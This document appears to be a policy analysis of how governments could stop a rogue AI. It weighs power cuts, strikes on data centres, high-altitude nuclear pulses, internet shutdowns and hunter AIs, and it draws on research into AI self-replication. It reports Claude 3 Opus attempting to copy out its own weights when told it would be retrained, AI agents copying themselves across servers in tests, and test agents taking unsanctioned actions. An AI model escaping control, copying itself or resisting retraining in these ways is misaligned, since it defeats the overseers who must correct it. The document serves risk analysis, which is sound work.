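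A sudden cut could also disturb the grid, since power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. The two Virginia incidents each removed less than 2,000 MW of demand, and the regional grid operator, PJM, coped by quickly reducing supply. Its head of operations said they had caused concern, though not an emergency, and wondered what would happen at 3,000 or 5,000 MW. Colossus 2 would need roughly 1,500 to 1,900 MW, based on Epoch AI's figure for its computers plus cooling and other overheads. If a site of that size took all its power from the grid, cutting it off would cause about as large a drop in demand as the ones PJM handled, but cutting off several at once could black out the surrounding areas.

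### The drones that hit Amazon's data centres

No government is known to have bombed a data centre to stop an AI. The closest thing to evidence comes from the 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel. Early on 1 March, drones damaged three Gulf data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing provider. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that, according to AWS, drones "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and a strike near the third, in Bahrain, damaged infrastructure there. Reuters called the attack in the Emirates the first known case of military action disrupting a major American technology company's data centre, according to Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*.

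Accounts differ on whether Iran meant to hit these buildings. Clancy and Naugle (2026) write in *AI Sovereignty* that Iran deliberately targeted the two Emirati sites, but that debris from a downed drone caused the damage in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware reported soon after the attack that it was unclear whether AWS was the intended target. According to the article *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed they chose the Bahrain facility because it did work for the US military.

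The strikes caused structural damage, interrupted power and, in some places, led to water damage from firefighting, according to an AWS statement quoted by Fortune (2026). 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reported early on that around 60 AWS services were down in the region.

AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centres far enough apart to back one another up. The attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates and impaired one in Bahrain, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. Many customers had planned for the loss of only one zone, so their plans failed. The third Emirati zone stayed online but had problems because it depended on systems in the other two, according to Rallies' *Drone Strikes Damage AWS UAE, Bahrain Data Centers Causing Service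 Outages*, which lists rented servers, file storage and databases among the affected services. The outages disrupted banking, payments, ride-sharing and food delivery, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. Government bodies were also among the users, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026).

The disruption lasted at least ten days. AWS warned on 3 March that recovery would be "prolonged", and services in the affected regions were still impaired on 11 March. On 24 March the company confirmed a disruption in Bahrain after more drone attacks in the area but did not specify any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). This second incident makes it hard to say when the effects of the first ended.

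Early in March, AWS said it was shifting computing to other regions, and after the second incident it was helping customers migrate to servers elsewhere in the world. News reports of its statements gave no figure for how much was moved. The US military was running an unclassified version of Claude on AWS and did not disclose whether the attacks had affected it.

### Destroying a service and destroying an AI

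Conventional weapons can put a data centre out of action. Clancy and Naugle conclude that expensive sites full of delicate equipment are vulnerable to cheap long-range drones. Fire, water and the loss of power all helped to keep the data centres offline, so the attackers did not have to flatten the buildings. An AI running only in one of the two Emirati zones would probably have stopped.

A rogue AI running in the buildings hit by the Gulf strikes might not have stayed stopped. It could have escaped by restarting on servers in another region, as a bank can to recover from an attack. This might even be easier for the AI, which needs its weights, a network link and enough chips to run one copy, whereas a bank must restore its customer records and payment connections before it can open. Losing the original site might do the AI little harm if it had already placed a copy elsewhere, but otherwise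 it would have nothing to move. We can't tell from the Gulf strikes which is more likely, because nothing in the buildings was trying to survive.

They also provide little evidence about what happens to stored data. AWS advised its customers to make backups after the attack, according to Rallies, which suggests that much of the data on the drives remained readable. A government trying to neutralise an AI would have to make sure that nobody could recover the weights from the wreckage, and would need people on the ground to check, not just satellite pictures of the damage.

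A strike may also destroy the network records that would show whether the AI's weights were ever copied off the site. Some traces would survive at internet carriers, but the government might never learn whether other copies existed.

For these reasons, bombing makes little sense on a government's own territory. Police or soldiers who can enter the building can turn off the servers and generators and keep the drives and logs, without destroying a building that cost tens of billions of dollars. Air strikes become useful when friendly forces can't get inside, usually because the building is in another country. That country's reaction may then matter more than the damage to the data centre.

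Strikes on a shared site also hurt people who have nothing to do with the AI. The firm in the colocation example rents only part of a building, which might also house a hospital's records system or a payment company. The Gulf outages suggest how quickly the public would feel the loss. A power cut would disrupt the same services, but someone can turn the power back on the next morning.

### What a nuclear weapon would add

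A nuclear weapon would add almost nothing except casualties to an attack on an ordinary data centre. Big AI sites are surface buildings that can be measured from satellite images, and drone attacks have already shown that smaller explosives can damage them. Extra explosive power is useful only where conventional weapons would fail, perhaps because the site is deep underground or has air defences that stop most incoming weapons. An attacker might need to get many conventional weapons through, but only one nuclear weapon.

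Burying a big data centre is harder than burying a command bunker. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a buried 100 MW site needs both a 100 MW power supply and a way to remove about 100 MW of heat. Much of the power and cooling equipment has to reach the surface, where conventional weapons might disable it without hitting the chips. A small installation, big enough to run a few copies of one model, would be easier to protect. It would also be easier to hide, so it is less likely to be a known site.

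The number of people a nuclear strike would kill or injure is hard to predict but could be enormous. *Effects of Nuclear Earth-Penetrator and Other Weapons*, a 2005 report by the US National Research Council, examined nuclear weapons designed to penetrate the ground before exploding. It concluded that they could not go deep enough to contain their own effects, and that they would cause about as many casualties as a weapon of the same yield exploding at the surface. For attacks in or near densely populated cities, it estimated from thousands to more than a million casualties, depending mainly on the weapon's yield. For remote areas, it estimated from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, with the highest numbers for high-yield weapons and unfavourable winds. Those estimates were for strikes on military bunkers, but fallout would spread in the same way from a buried data centre.

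In the formula for when force makes sense, a nuclear weapon raises *D*, the damage from the attack, and very probably *R*, the harm from other states' reactions, but it can also raise *q*, the chance that force prevents the catastrophe. At a known site, *q* depends on whether the weapon disables the hardware and whether the AI has a copy elsewhere. The example here uses invented numbers and treats these two factors as independent, with a 50 per cent chance that there is no other copy.

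If a conventional strike has a 90 per cent chance of disabling a surface site, *q* is 45 per cent. A nuclear weapon that was certain to work would raise it to 50 per cent. For a buried site where a conventional strike has only a 20 per cent chance, the same weapon would raise *q* much more, from 10 per cent to 50. No weapon, however large, could raise *q* above 50 per cent at either site, because half the time the AI is also somewhere else.

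A nuclear explosion would be more likely than an ordinary bomb to destroy the drives, and so to neutralise the AI stored on them. But for months afterwards, the ruins would be too radioactive for investigators to search safely. A nuclear strike could therefore be justified only in the unusual case where the AI is at a site that conventional weapons cannot disable and no friendly force can enter, and there is good evidence that no copy has left. Collecting that evidence from a sealed bunker in a hostile country would be very difficult.

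### Why Vermeer left strikes out

Vermeer didn't include physical strikes among the options he analysed for RAND. He was considering a rogue AI distributed around the world, and strikes are hard to scale globally. Each strike needs a known target, a weapon that can reach it and a government willing to attack the country it is in. Destroying every site in Epoch AI's September 2026 database would mean bombing much of the world's most expensive infrastructure, and more than half of the world's AI computing capacity would still be running.

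His reason applies to an AI that has spread, so it isn't an argument against striking one that is still in a single place. For an AI on thousands of unlisted machines, he looked instead at measures that don't require finding each machine first, including a nuclear explosion high above the ground.

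## A nuclear burst at high altitude

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) could in principle disable computers over a wide area, and a country could cause one alone and at short notice. Those are Vermeer's main reasons for considering it against a rogue AI that has spread. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026), he says that people suggest "wild options" like this without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solve.

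### How the explosion makes the pulse

Vermeer takes much of his physics from *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* (Savage, Gilbert and Radasky, 2010), a technical report for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A nuclear explosion gives off a very short flash of gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but carry more energy. Those that head downwards hit air molecules in the upper atmosphere and knock electrons loose. The Earth's magnetic field turns these electrons the same way at almost the same moment. Together they form an electric current, which sends out radio waves much as the current in a transmitter's aerial does. The waves reach the ground as one extremely short pulse. People below would feel no blast and receive no radiation from the weapon.

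The pulse carries little energy. In an example from Savage and colleagues, a 500-kiloton weapon exploding 75 km up produces a pulse that delivers about 1,460 kilowatt-hours, or what an American household uses in 53 days, over some three million square kilometres. Where the pulse is strongest, a square metre receives about as much energy as it would get in three minutes from a 10-kilowatt FM radio transmitter a mile away. But the energy arrives within tens of billionths of a second, and it can damage modern chips because their microscopic parts work at only a few volts. If a machine is switched on, the pulse can also cause a short circuit that lets the machine's own power supply damage it.

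A larger bomb does not produce a proportionally stronger pulse, because the explosion also makes the air conduct electricity, which limits how strong the field can get. Engineers therefore use 50,000 volts per metre as the standard figure for the strongest field on the ground.

That fast pulse is called E1. Two slower parts follow it, E2 and E3. The figures below come from Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*, and the comparisons with lightning and solar storms come from Horton (2019), *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*.

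| Part | Duration | Strength at the worst spot | Resembles | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Peaks within a few billionths of a second | Up to 50,000 volts per metre | Nothing common in nature | Electronics |
| E2 | From a millionth to a hundredth of a second | About 100 volts per metre | A nearby lightning strike | Little expected for the transmission grid |
| E3 | From a second to several minutes | Tens of volts per kilometre | A severe solar storm | Long power lines and transformers |

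E3, by contrast, occurs because the explosion distorts the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through long conductors. At 20 volts per kilometre, a 200 km power line would pick up 4,000 volts, while a one-centimetre conductor would pick up 0.0002 volts. E3 therefore has no direct effect on a chip, but it can shut down the grid that powers it.

E3 drives nearly steady, one-way currents through transformers built for alternating current. These currents magnetise the iron core so strongly that the transformer overheats and draws extra power from the grid. If this happens to many transformers at once, the voltage can collapse across a region. A solar storm in March 1989 affected Quebec's grid in a similar way and left six million people without power for at least nine hours.

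E1 threatens the grid as well, because power stations and substations now rely on electronics. Savage and colleagues calculate that E1 drives currents of up to hundreds of amperes through an overhead wire 100 metres long. Some of that current can reach the relays, the devices that disconnect faulty equipment before it does more damage.

### What happened in 1962

Nearly all the direct evidence comes from a few explosions that the United States and the Soviet Union set off in the early 1960s. The best known is Starfish Prime. On the night of 8 July 1962, Hawaiian time, the United States exploded a warhead of about 1.45 megatons 250 miles above Johnston Island in the Pacific, nearly 900 miles from Hawaii.

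Some of Hawaii's street lights went out, and Kauai lost its communications with the other islands, according to *Sixty Years After, Physicists Model Electromagnetic Pulse of a Once-Secret Nuclear Test* (Boatman, 2022). HDIAC, a research service of the US Defense Department, adds that burglar alarms went off and circuit breakers opened. The pulse was far larger than physicists had predicted.

The street lights are the most quoted case of damage, but the damage was small. In *Did High-Altitude EMP Cause the Hawaiian Streetlight Incident?*, Vittitoe (1989) examined the case for Sandia National Laboratories. About 30 strings of lights failed, or 1 per cent of the total. A severe storm would typically have knocked out about four. The pulse blew a fuse in each failed circuit but did not harm the bulbs. Crews could fix the fuse by filing its lead discs clean and putting it back.

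Vittitoe concluded that the pulse did cause the failures. One of the failed circuits lay at an angle that let the voltage build up as the pulse swept along it, and even there the voltage barely reached the level needed to blow the fuse. Starfish Prime therefore shows that a burst can affect equipment on the ground nearly 900 miles away, but it gives little support to the idea that everything electrical would fail.

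The effects in Hawaii in 1962 are a poor guide to what would happen to a modern data centre, because Hawaii's electronics mostly used vacuum tubes and its grid had bulky mechanical relays. Modern chips are about a million times more sensitive to E1, according to The Space Review, an online space magazine. Savage and colleagues say only that the pulse would probably cause more trouble today. They consider the Soviet tests more relevant because those took place over land. The equipment there was also old, but the tests still damaged power-line insulators, communication lines, diesel generators and radar.

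The harm in space was much greater. Boatman reports that the explosion damaged at least a third of the 24 satellites then in orbit. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, names six of them, including the communications satellite Telstar, a British satellite and a Soviet one. Much of the danger to satellites comes from the electrons such an explosion releases, which the Earth's magnetic field can trap in orbit. Several thousand satellites now pass through the layer where Starfish Prime exploded, and a country using HEMP against an AI could not spare its own satellites or those of its allies.

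In 1963 the two governments agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Nobody has exposed a modern city to a real HEMP, so every current estimate relies on models and on laboratory equipment that imitates the pulse.

### Vermeer's four assumptions

Vermeer considers a plan that would use E1 to wreck the electronics a rogue AI runs on. He treats the damage from E3 mainly as a side effect, though he suggests that future work might consider using it on purpose to deprive an AI of power. In his view, the plan makes sense only if four things are true:

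1. The pulse would damage or disrupt enough of the electronics on the ground.
2. Enough suitable weapons, and the means to deliver them, would be available.
3. The attack would do more harm to the AI's pursuit of its goals than to humanity's efforts to survive.
4. Other nuclear-armed states would be unlikely to answer with a massive nuclear attack.

He thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four hold, especially if the attack has to work worldwide. The danger of retaliation may be the most serious obstacle, but the plan has problems even before any other government reacts.

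### Would enough computers fail?

A field of 50,000 volts per metre puts about 500 volts across a conductor one centimetre long, which Vermeer says could permanently damage small components. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts the field to a tenth. Brick and concrete give less protection, but it is still useful.

Most places would never experience the full field anyway. It is strongest in a crescent on one side of the point below the explosion and weak over most of the remaining area. In the example of a burst at 75 km, the average across the whole exposed area is only about 10 per cent of the maximum. Combining the two reductions gives these rough figures:

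| Position of the conductor | Field (volts per metre) | Volts across 1 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest point, outdoors | 50,000 | 500 |
| Strongest point, in a metal-clad, windowless building | 5,000 | 50 |
| Average point, outdoors | 5,200 | 52 |
| Average point, in a metal-clad, windowless building | 520 | 5 |

Five volts is close to what many electronic circuits normally use. But servers have plenty of wiring longer than a centimetre, and by the same arithmetic a metre of unshielded cable in the last of these positions would pick up about 500 volts. Real buildings also have doors, air vents and cables, all of which can let the pulse in. Power cables conduct it, but glass-fibre data cables don't unless they contain metal. The result would depend on details that differ between buildings, and often between machines.

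Vermeer suspects big computing sites may be especially well shielded because of how they are built. If he is right, the pulse would be least effective against the hardware an attacker would most want to disable. Computers in wooden houses have less protection, but so do computers people depend on, such as those in doctors' surgeries.

Some of the affected machines would only need a restart. Engineers distinguish this kind of temporary fault, called upset, from permanent damage, but they can't easily predict in a laboratory which one a complicated system will suffer. If an AI's servers restarted after ten minutes, the attack would have delayed it by only that long. Damage can also remain hidden until somebody needs the broken part, so officials might not know for weeks how well the attack had worked.

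Vermeer thinks a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse might work better against the electricity supply. The effect would then be a very destructive power cut. The pulse might also disable some data centres' backup generators, since the Soviet tests damaged diesel generators, but nobody could count on that.

He sees no practical way to determine how much damage a HEMP would do without setting one off. A government would have to commit dozens of nuclear weapons to an attack whose main effect it had never been able to test.

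### How many weapons it would take

A burst at a suitable height exposes more than a million square kilometres to its electromagnetic pulse, but Vermeer estimates that only about 100,000 of them, an area roughly the size of Iceland, would experience over three-quarters of the maximum field. The contiguous United States covers about eight million square kilometres, so covering it at that strength would take about 80 bursts if these areas fitted together perfectly. Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100.

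For a global attack he uses an example in which the pulse has to cover a tenth of the Earth's land:

150 million km² × 10% ÷ 100,000 km² per burst = 150 bursts

Covering all the land at that field strength would take 1,500 weapons. A weaker field would take fewer, but the weaker the field, the greater the chance that the computers keep working.

The United States and Russia each have several thousand nuclear warheads, so 150 would be a small part of either arsenal. China has hundreds and might be able to provide that many. For Britain, France, India or Pakistan, 150 would be most or a large part of the arsenal. Covering all land would take about as many warheads as the 1,550 that the New START treaty of 2010 allowed the United States and Russia each to deploy on long-range missiles and bombers.

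Counting warheads alone makes the task look easier than it is, because the weapons also need suitable designs and missiles that can reach the right places, and any used in the attack could no longer deter other countries. Vermeer assumes there would be enough for a limited set of targets, such as all of one nation's data centres. But a government that knows where those data centres are has less destructive options, and he suggests cutting power to the cluster or region instead.

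The bursts could not all go off at once either, because each one ionises the atmosphere (strips electrons from its molecules), and the air needs time to recover before another burst can produce a full pulse. Vermeer does not know how long that would take. During any gap, an AI running in areas not yet hit would have time to react, and other governments would see one nuclear explosion after another.

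A tenth of the land might hold most of the world's computers, since they are concentrated in rich and crowded regions. A large share of the people who would lose their electricity also live in those regions.

### The dispute over the damage

Experts disagree about what a single burst would do to a country's power grid. The US Congress set up the EMP Commission in the early 2000s to study the danger, and the commission named electricity as one of the systems that most concerned it. Its chairman, William Graham, warned in 2017 that even a weapon of 10 to 20 kilotons, about the size of those dropped on Japan, could threaten unprotected systems. A study for FERC, the US energy regulator, described high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) as potentially devastating to the grid.

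The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, reached a milder conclusion. It first found that the slow pulse (E3) from one burst would put only a limited number of large transformers at risk of overheating (EPRI, 2017). In 2019 it completed a three-year study of all three parts of the pulse, using laboratory tests and scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory (EPRI, 2019).

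As Power Magazine reports, EPRI found that a burst could damage relays and communications and black out a region, but it found no support for the idea of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years. It expected power to return about as quickly as after other large failures if utilities had already installed protection against E1. It was unsure how damaged relays would behave in a real event and what would happen to the controls at power stations.

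Critics attacked the study at once. Resilient Societies' *EPRI Study Admits EMP Threat to US Electric Grid* (2019), a press release from a group that campaigns to protect the grid, accused EPRI of finding widespread relay failures and then playing down the blackouts they could cause. EDTF (2019), a report by the Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group linked to the US Air Force, argued that EPRI's tests produced relay failure rates that were much too low, and that EPRI had placed its hypothetical explosions where they would not create the strongest fields. It also accused EPRI of wrongly implying that only megaton weapons cause serious effects. The physics supports the critics on that last point, at least for E1, whose strength depends little on the size of the bomb.

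Both sides have interests at stake. Utilities would have to pay for much of the protection, and EPRI's president called the project the largest collaboration of utilities on the subject. Metatech, where Savage and Radasky worked, had tested grid equipment for the EMP Commission. Laboratory tests on actual equipment are still better evidence than general warnings about society, and for a single burst, EPRI's regional blackout seems more plausible than a nationwide collapse.

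That reassurance doesn't apply to an attack on a rogue AI. *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from EEI, the utilities' trade association, makes clear that EPRI modelled one explosion, while Vermeer calculates that it would take 50 or more to cover a country the size of the United States. EPRI also studied only the high-voltage transmission system. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Randy Horton, who worked on the study, warns readers not to think that the study has solved the problem, because a HEMP "would hit everything".

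If EPRI is right and the grid recovers quickly, people suffer less, but an AI that depends on the grid also gets its power back sooner. If the EMP Commission is right, the attack is more likely to deprive the AI of power permanently, but it also kills far more people. In the formula for when force makes sense, *q* (the chance that force prevents the catastrophe) and *D* (the damage from the attack) therefore tend to rise and fall together. An advocate of HEMP can't use the Commission's figures to estimate *q* and EPRI's to estimate *D*.

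### A long blackout

Daily Energy Insider's *EPRI report says existing tech would protect U.S. grid against electromagnetic pulses* quotes Horton's warning that losing electricity for months could severely affect national security and society. Radasky (2014), in *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse*, lists food, water, communications, transport, financial services and emergency services among the systems that could fail along with the grid.

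Water would run short early, because treatment works and most pumping stations need electricity and the water in tanks and towers would last only a limited time. Sewage pumps would stop too. People would start drinking from rivers and ponds, in some places with untreated sewage flowing into them, and disease would break out.

Food would spoil in refrigerators within days. Shops depend on frequent deliveries, and their suppliers use computers to take orders and payments. Most lorries would probably still start, since Savage and colleagues doubt that the pulse would stop more than a very small fraction of vehicles. But drivers would have difficulty finding fuel, because filling stations and refineries also need power. Farms would have trouble running irrigation and milking machines, and later getting fertiliser.

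Hospitals have generators, but the pulse may have damaged some of them, and the rest would need deliveries of diesel. People who need dialysis, ventilators or oxygen machines would be among the first to die. Insulin and many vaccines have to stay cool. Even medicines that keep at room temperature would run out once factories and distributors stopped. Patients would also have trouble calling an ambulance.

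In an ordinary blackout, nearby regions that still have power send repair crews, spare parts and food. If 50 or more bursts covered the whole country, there might be no such region within reach. Utilities would compete for the same replacement transformers, which manufacturers build mostly to order. The food and medical stockpiles that Gruetzemacher recommends would save many lives in the first weeks, but they would have to be enormous to last a year.

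The most alarming estimate is that a year-long nationwide blackout could kill up to nine in ten Americans. The blog energyskeptic, which covers energy shortages, attributes it to the EMP Commission. The figure is better treated as an upper limit than as a forecast, since no society of that size has ever lost electricity for a year. A tenth of that toll would still be about 30 million people. The number of deaths would depend on how much power people could restore, how much help came from abroad and whether order held.

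### Could it be worth the cost?

Someone who believes that a rogue AI is about to kill everyone can accept all of this and still favour the attack, because extinction is permanent, while a country can recover even from a blackout that kills most of its people. Vox argues more mildly that in some extreme scenarios it might be worth destroying much of the digital world to get rid of the AI.

The reply is right in some cases, but the formula shows that it fails in others. Suppose that extinction would kill eight billion people, that the bursts would kill 300 million, and that no other country would retaliate. The attack then passes the test if *p* × *q* is above 3.75 per cent, where *p* is the chance that the AI would otherwise cause the catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the attack would stop it. If the bursts instead cover the most populated tenth of the world's land and kill a billion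 people, the threshold rises to 12.5 per cent. An attack with only a 10 per cent chance of stopping the AI would then fail the test even if extinction were otherwise certain.

Advocates could answer that extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born, a harm so much greater than eight billion deaths that almost any chance of success would seem to justify the attack. This argument assumes that the attack would improve humanity's chances. It might not, which is why Vermeer's third assumption is needed. People would need computers, telephones and electricity to fight whatever remained of the AI, and the AI might recover first if it had shielded robots or could restore itself from backups.

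Suppose humanity had a 40 per cent chance of surviving without the attack and a 30 per cent chance after it. The attack would then make extinction more likely, so caring more about future generations would strengthen the case against it.

The attack looks most useful against an AI that relies on the same grid and data centres as everyone else and has no factories or robots of its own. Some people can survive without electricity, but such an AI could not run at all. However, deliberately shutting off the power would achieve much the same result with far less destruction. Operators could then restore power to hospitals and waterworks first, using equipment that still worked. HEMP would have an advantage only if nobody could operate the controls for the power supply, which is the circumstance in which Gruetzemacher briefly mentions it.

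Neither method would reliably erase the AI. An unpowered drive in a cupboard, with no long cables attached, is among the things a pulse is least likely to damage. A country might spend a year rebuilding its grid and then have to search every surviving machine for copies of the AI before it could safely reconnect the machines.

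## An AI that has copied itself widely

A copy of an AI on a drive does nothing until someone or something runs it, and a catastrophe would probably take many running copies, on hardware that most places don't have. Many people object that force is useless against an AI with thousands of copies because a bomb or a power cut stops only the ones it reaches. This objection assumes that any copy, anywhere, is a threat, and only then would it be necessary to search every surviving machine.

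### Which copies matter

Stored copies are the hardest to get rid of. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) used a Chinese model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, whose weights take up about 119 gigabytes. The developer has published the weights, so even if a government deleted every copy it knew of, anyone with another copy could put the model back online. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so a rogue version of one would start with far fewer copies.

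The copies also need chips to run. Air and colleagues ran the Qwen model on two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. Smaller models from the same family ran on a single older chip for $1 to $2 an hour. Universities, companies and cloud providers all have machines like these, and no government has a complete list of them.

It is harder to say how many copies could do serious harm, because nobody knows what that would take, but hardware does set some limits. Ten thousand copies of a model with a trillion weights, at sixteen H100s each, would need 160,000 H100s, which in practice means large data centres. Suppose the authorities shut those data centres down and only ten copies survive, on rented machines elsewhere. If the work divides evenly among copies, the AI would then need a year to do what it used to do in about nine hours, which would give people time to look for the remaining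 copies.

How reassuring this is depends on what ten copies could do. A sufficiently capable AI might need only one copy to break into a power company or earn enough money to rent more chips. The moderately dangerous AI in Colgan and colleagues' example got into hospitals and utilities from leased space in a single building.

### What the copying tests found

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on tasks an AI would need to complete to copy itself, such as obtaining computing power and installing a model on it. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on eleven of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

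AISI thinks these models would probably still fail in real-world conditions. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would mean completing several of them in sequence without anyone noticing. An AI with an independent 60 per cent chance of success at each of four stages would get through all four only 13 per cent of the time. The models were also better at getting money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI therefore concludes that a model probably can't copy itself if it can't do all the tasks, and might still fail even if it can.

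In 2026, Air and colleagues, who work with the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, instructed AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, install a model there and get it to answer requests. Success rates rose steeply from one generation of models to the next.

| Model | Released | Runs that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
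| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

These rates leave out the runs in which a model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The Qwen models did copy themselves, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19 per cent of runs and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33 per cent.

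In another demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a machine in Canada to one in the United States. That copy made another in Finland, which made another in India. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened after the first instruction.

The conditions were easy, though. Each server had one simple flaw and none of the usual defences, and the researchers told the agents where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle on the open internet would be finding a vulnerable server that also has suitable chips. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* cites a September 2025 paper that argued that making copies does not by itself make an AI dangerous, and that its objectives, persistence and access to tools and networks matter far more.

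In October 2026 Anthropic reported that small models could also spread across household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, points out that these models are cheap and that anyone can obtain them. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do many of the necessary steps but struggled to complete the full sequence. Stronger models completed it in simplified tests.

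Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* adds two qualifications. The stronger models needed separate computing infrastructure, and the devices in the experiments were easier to get into than usual. "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator," the researchers wrote. They estimated that small models might be able to copy themselves by the end of 2026 if progress continued at the same pace, but called the date a rough projection.

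The two sources differ widely on how fast an AI could copy itself. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that a population of AIs on household devices might take days to double. At three days per doubling, one copy would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. In Air and colleagues' tests, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. At that rate, one copy would become about a thousand in five to ten hours, but only if suitable servers were as easy to find as in the laboratory.

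For now, the models that spread most easily are also the least capable. A model with nine billion weights ran on eight of the nine kinds of hardware that Anthropic tried, but it would be too small a threat to warrant nuclear weapons. A model capable enough to alarm a government needs better hardware, so fewer machines can run it.

An AI that is able to copy itself would also have to try. AISI saw no model attempt to copy itself spontaneously in the tests behind its 2025 report, although its *Incident Report* describes test agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in July 2026. Other researchers have provoked attempts under artificial conditions. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model tried to copy out its own weights in 35 to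 80 per cent of trials, against 0.5 per cent in the comparison group.

The tests make a widely copied AI a reasonable thing to plan for. They don't show that one capable of catastrophe could spread today.

### Cutting off the internet

If the copies need the internet to spread and work together, shutting it down might contain them all without anyone having to find the machines they run on. Vermeer doubts that a government could do this. The internet has few central points of failure, if any, and a shutdown would require many network companies in different countries to act at almost the same moment. Most of those companies are probably outside the United States.

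Some measures might bring down much of the internet for a while. Vermeer worries that they would stop people from using it without stopping a capable AI, which might find other ways to communicate. Physically disconnecting the network would be more thorough, but he considers it impossible to do this completely and quickly enough to help. More than 600 undersea cables are in service or planned, and the internet also runs over satellites, land connections and the private networks of large technology companies.

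Shutting down the internet would disrupt banks, emergency services, traffic control, armed forces and the control systems of factories and utilities, which all depend on it to some degree. Vermeer expects massive economic harm, and serious harm to people if essential services stop for long. The people hunting for the AI would also lose remote access to the machines they needed to inspect.

Gruetzemacher sees more value in partial measures. Governments could disrupt the AI by cutting off some networks, although he expects that it would probably keep copying itself somewhere. The disruption could still give governments more time to deal with a population of AIs that doubles every few days.

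A national internet shutdown would achieve much less against an AI running on thousands of chips in one building than against one that has copied itself widely, because the chips communicate over the building's own cables. The shutdown would keep that AI from affecting the outside world, but so would disconnecting the building.

### Releasing another AI against it

Vermeer also considers using other software against the rogue AI. What he calls digital vermin would spread to as many computers as possible and use up their processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI on each machine and remove it. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other measures he examined, but calls them highly speculative. Nobody has shown that either would work against a capable AI.

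The vermin would have to spread and adapt faster than the rogue AI could clear them away. Their designers could build in an off switch, but the rogue AI might find it and use it. Without one, people might defeat the AI and then be unable to get rid of the vermin. In the meantime, the vermin would slow down other people's computers, including some that hospitals and utilities depend on.

An AI built to hunt down a rogue AI would have to be independent enough to outwit its target but restrained enough to obey its makers. Vermeer suspects that no system can be both. The hunter might lose under tight controls, but under loose ones it might become a second AI that nobody can stop.

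The hunter AI's best advantage is hardware, because a government can give it entire data centres while the rogue AI may have to find machines wherever it can. That advantage disappears if the government has already bombed the data centres or blacked out the country. Cutting off the internet would also hurt the hunter, because it could no longer reach most of the machines it was supposed to clean. Vermeer suggests using the measures in layers, starting with the AI tools, then an internet shutdown, and a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) only as a last resort. The order matters because each layer makes it harder to go back to the one before.

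Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful for neutralisation than for containment. They don't immediately deprive an AI of power, chips or networks, which are the quickest things to take away in an emergency. But if containment has cut the networks, technicians may have to carry the tools from machine to machine.

### When the power comes back on

Suppose a regional blackout has stopped the AI, but people are beginning to die for lack of medicine and clean water. The authorities must decide when to restore power. Gruetzemacher warns that if they do so before neutralising the AI, the danger will probably return at nearly its original level. It could even be worse, because an AI that kept records of its first attempt could learn from the failure.

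Delay favours the AI. More people die each day the electricity is off, while a stored copy of the AI needs no power to survive. Pressure to end the blackout will therefore grow whether or not investigators are making progress. A few weeks without any sign of the AI would be little evidence that it is gone, because an AI that has only stopped running would also show no activity.

Even a very good search may miss some copies. If investigators have a 99.9 per cent chance of finding any given copy, and there are 100 copies, they have about a 90 per cent chance of finding them all. If there are 10,000, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000, and they should expect to miss ten.

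Gruetzemacher says one sure way to stay safe is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely. A country might restore its electricity but keep its networks disconnected until it had replaced the equipment. He doubts that anyone would choose this unless the AI had already come close to destroying humanity.

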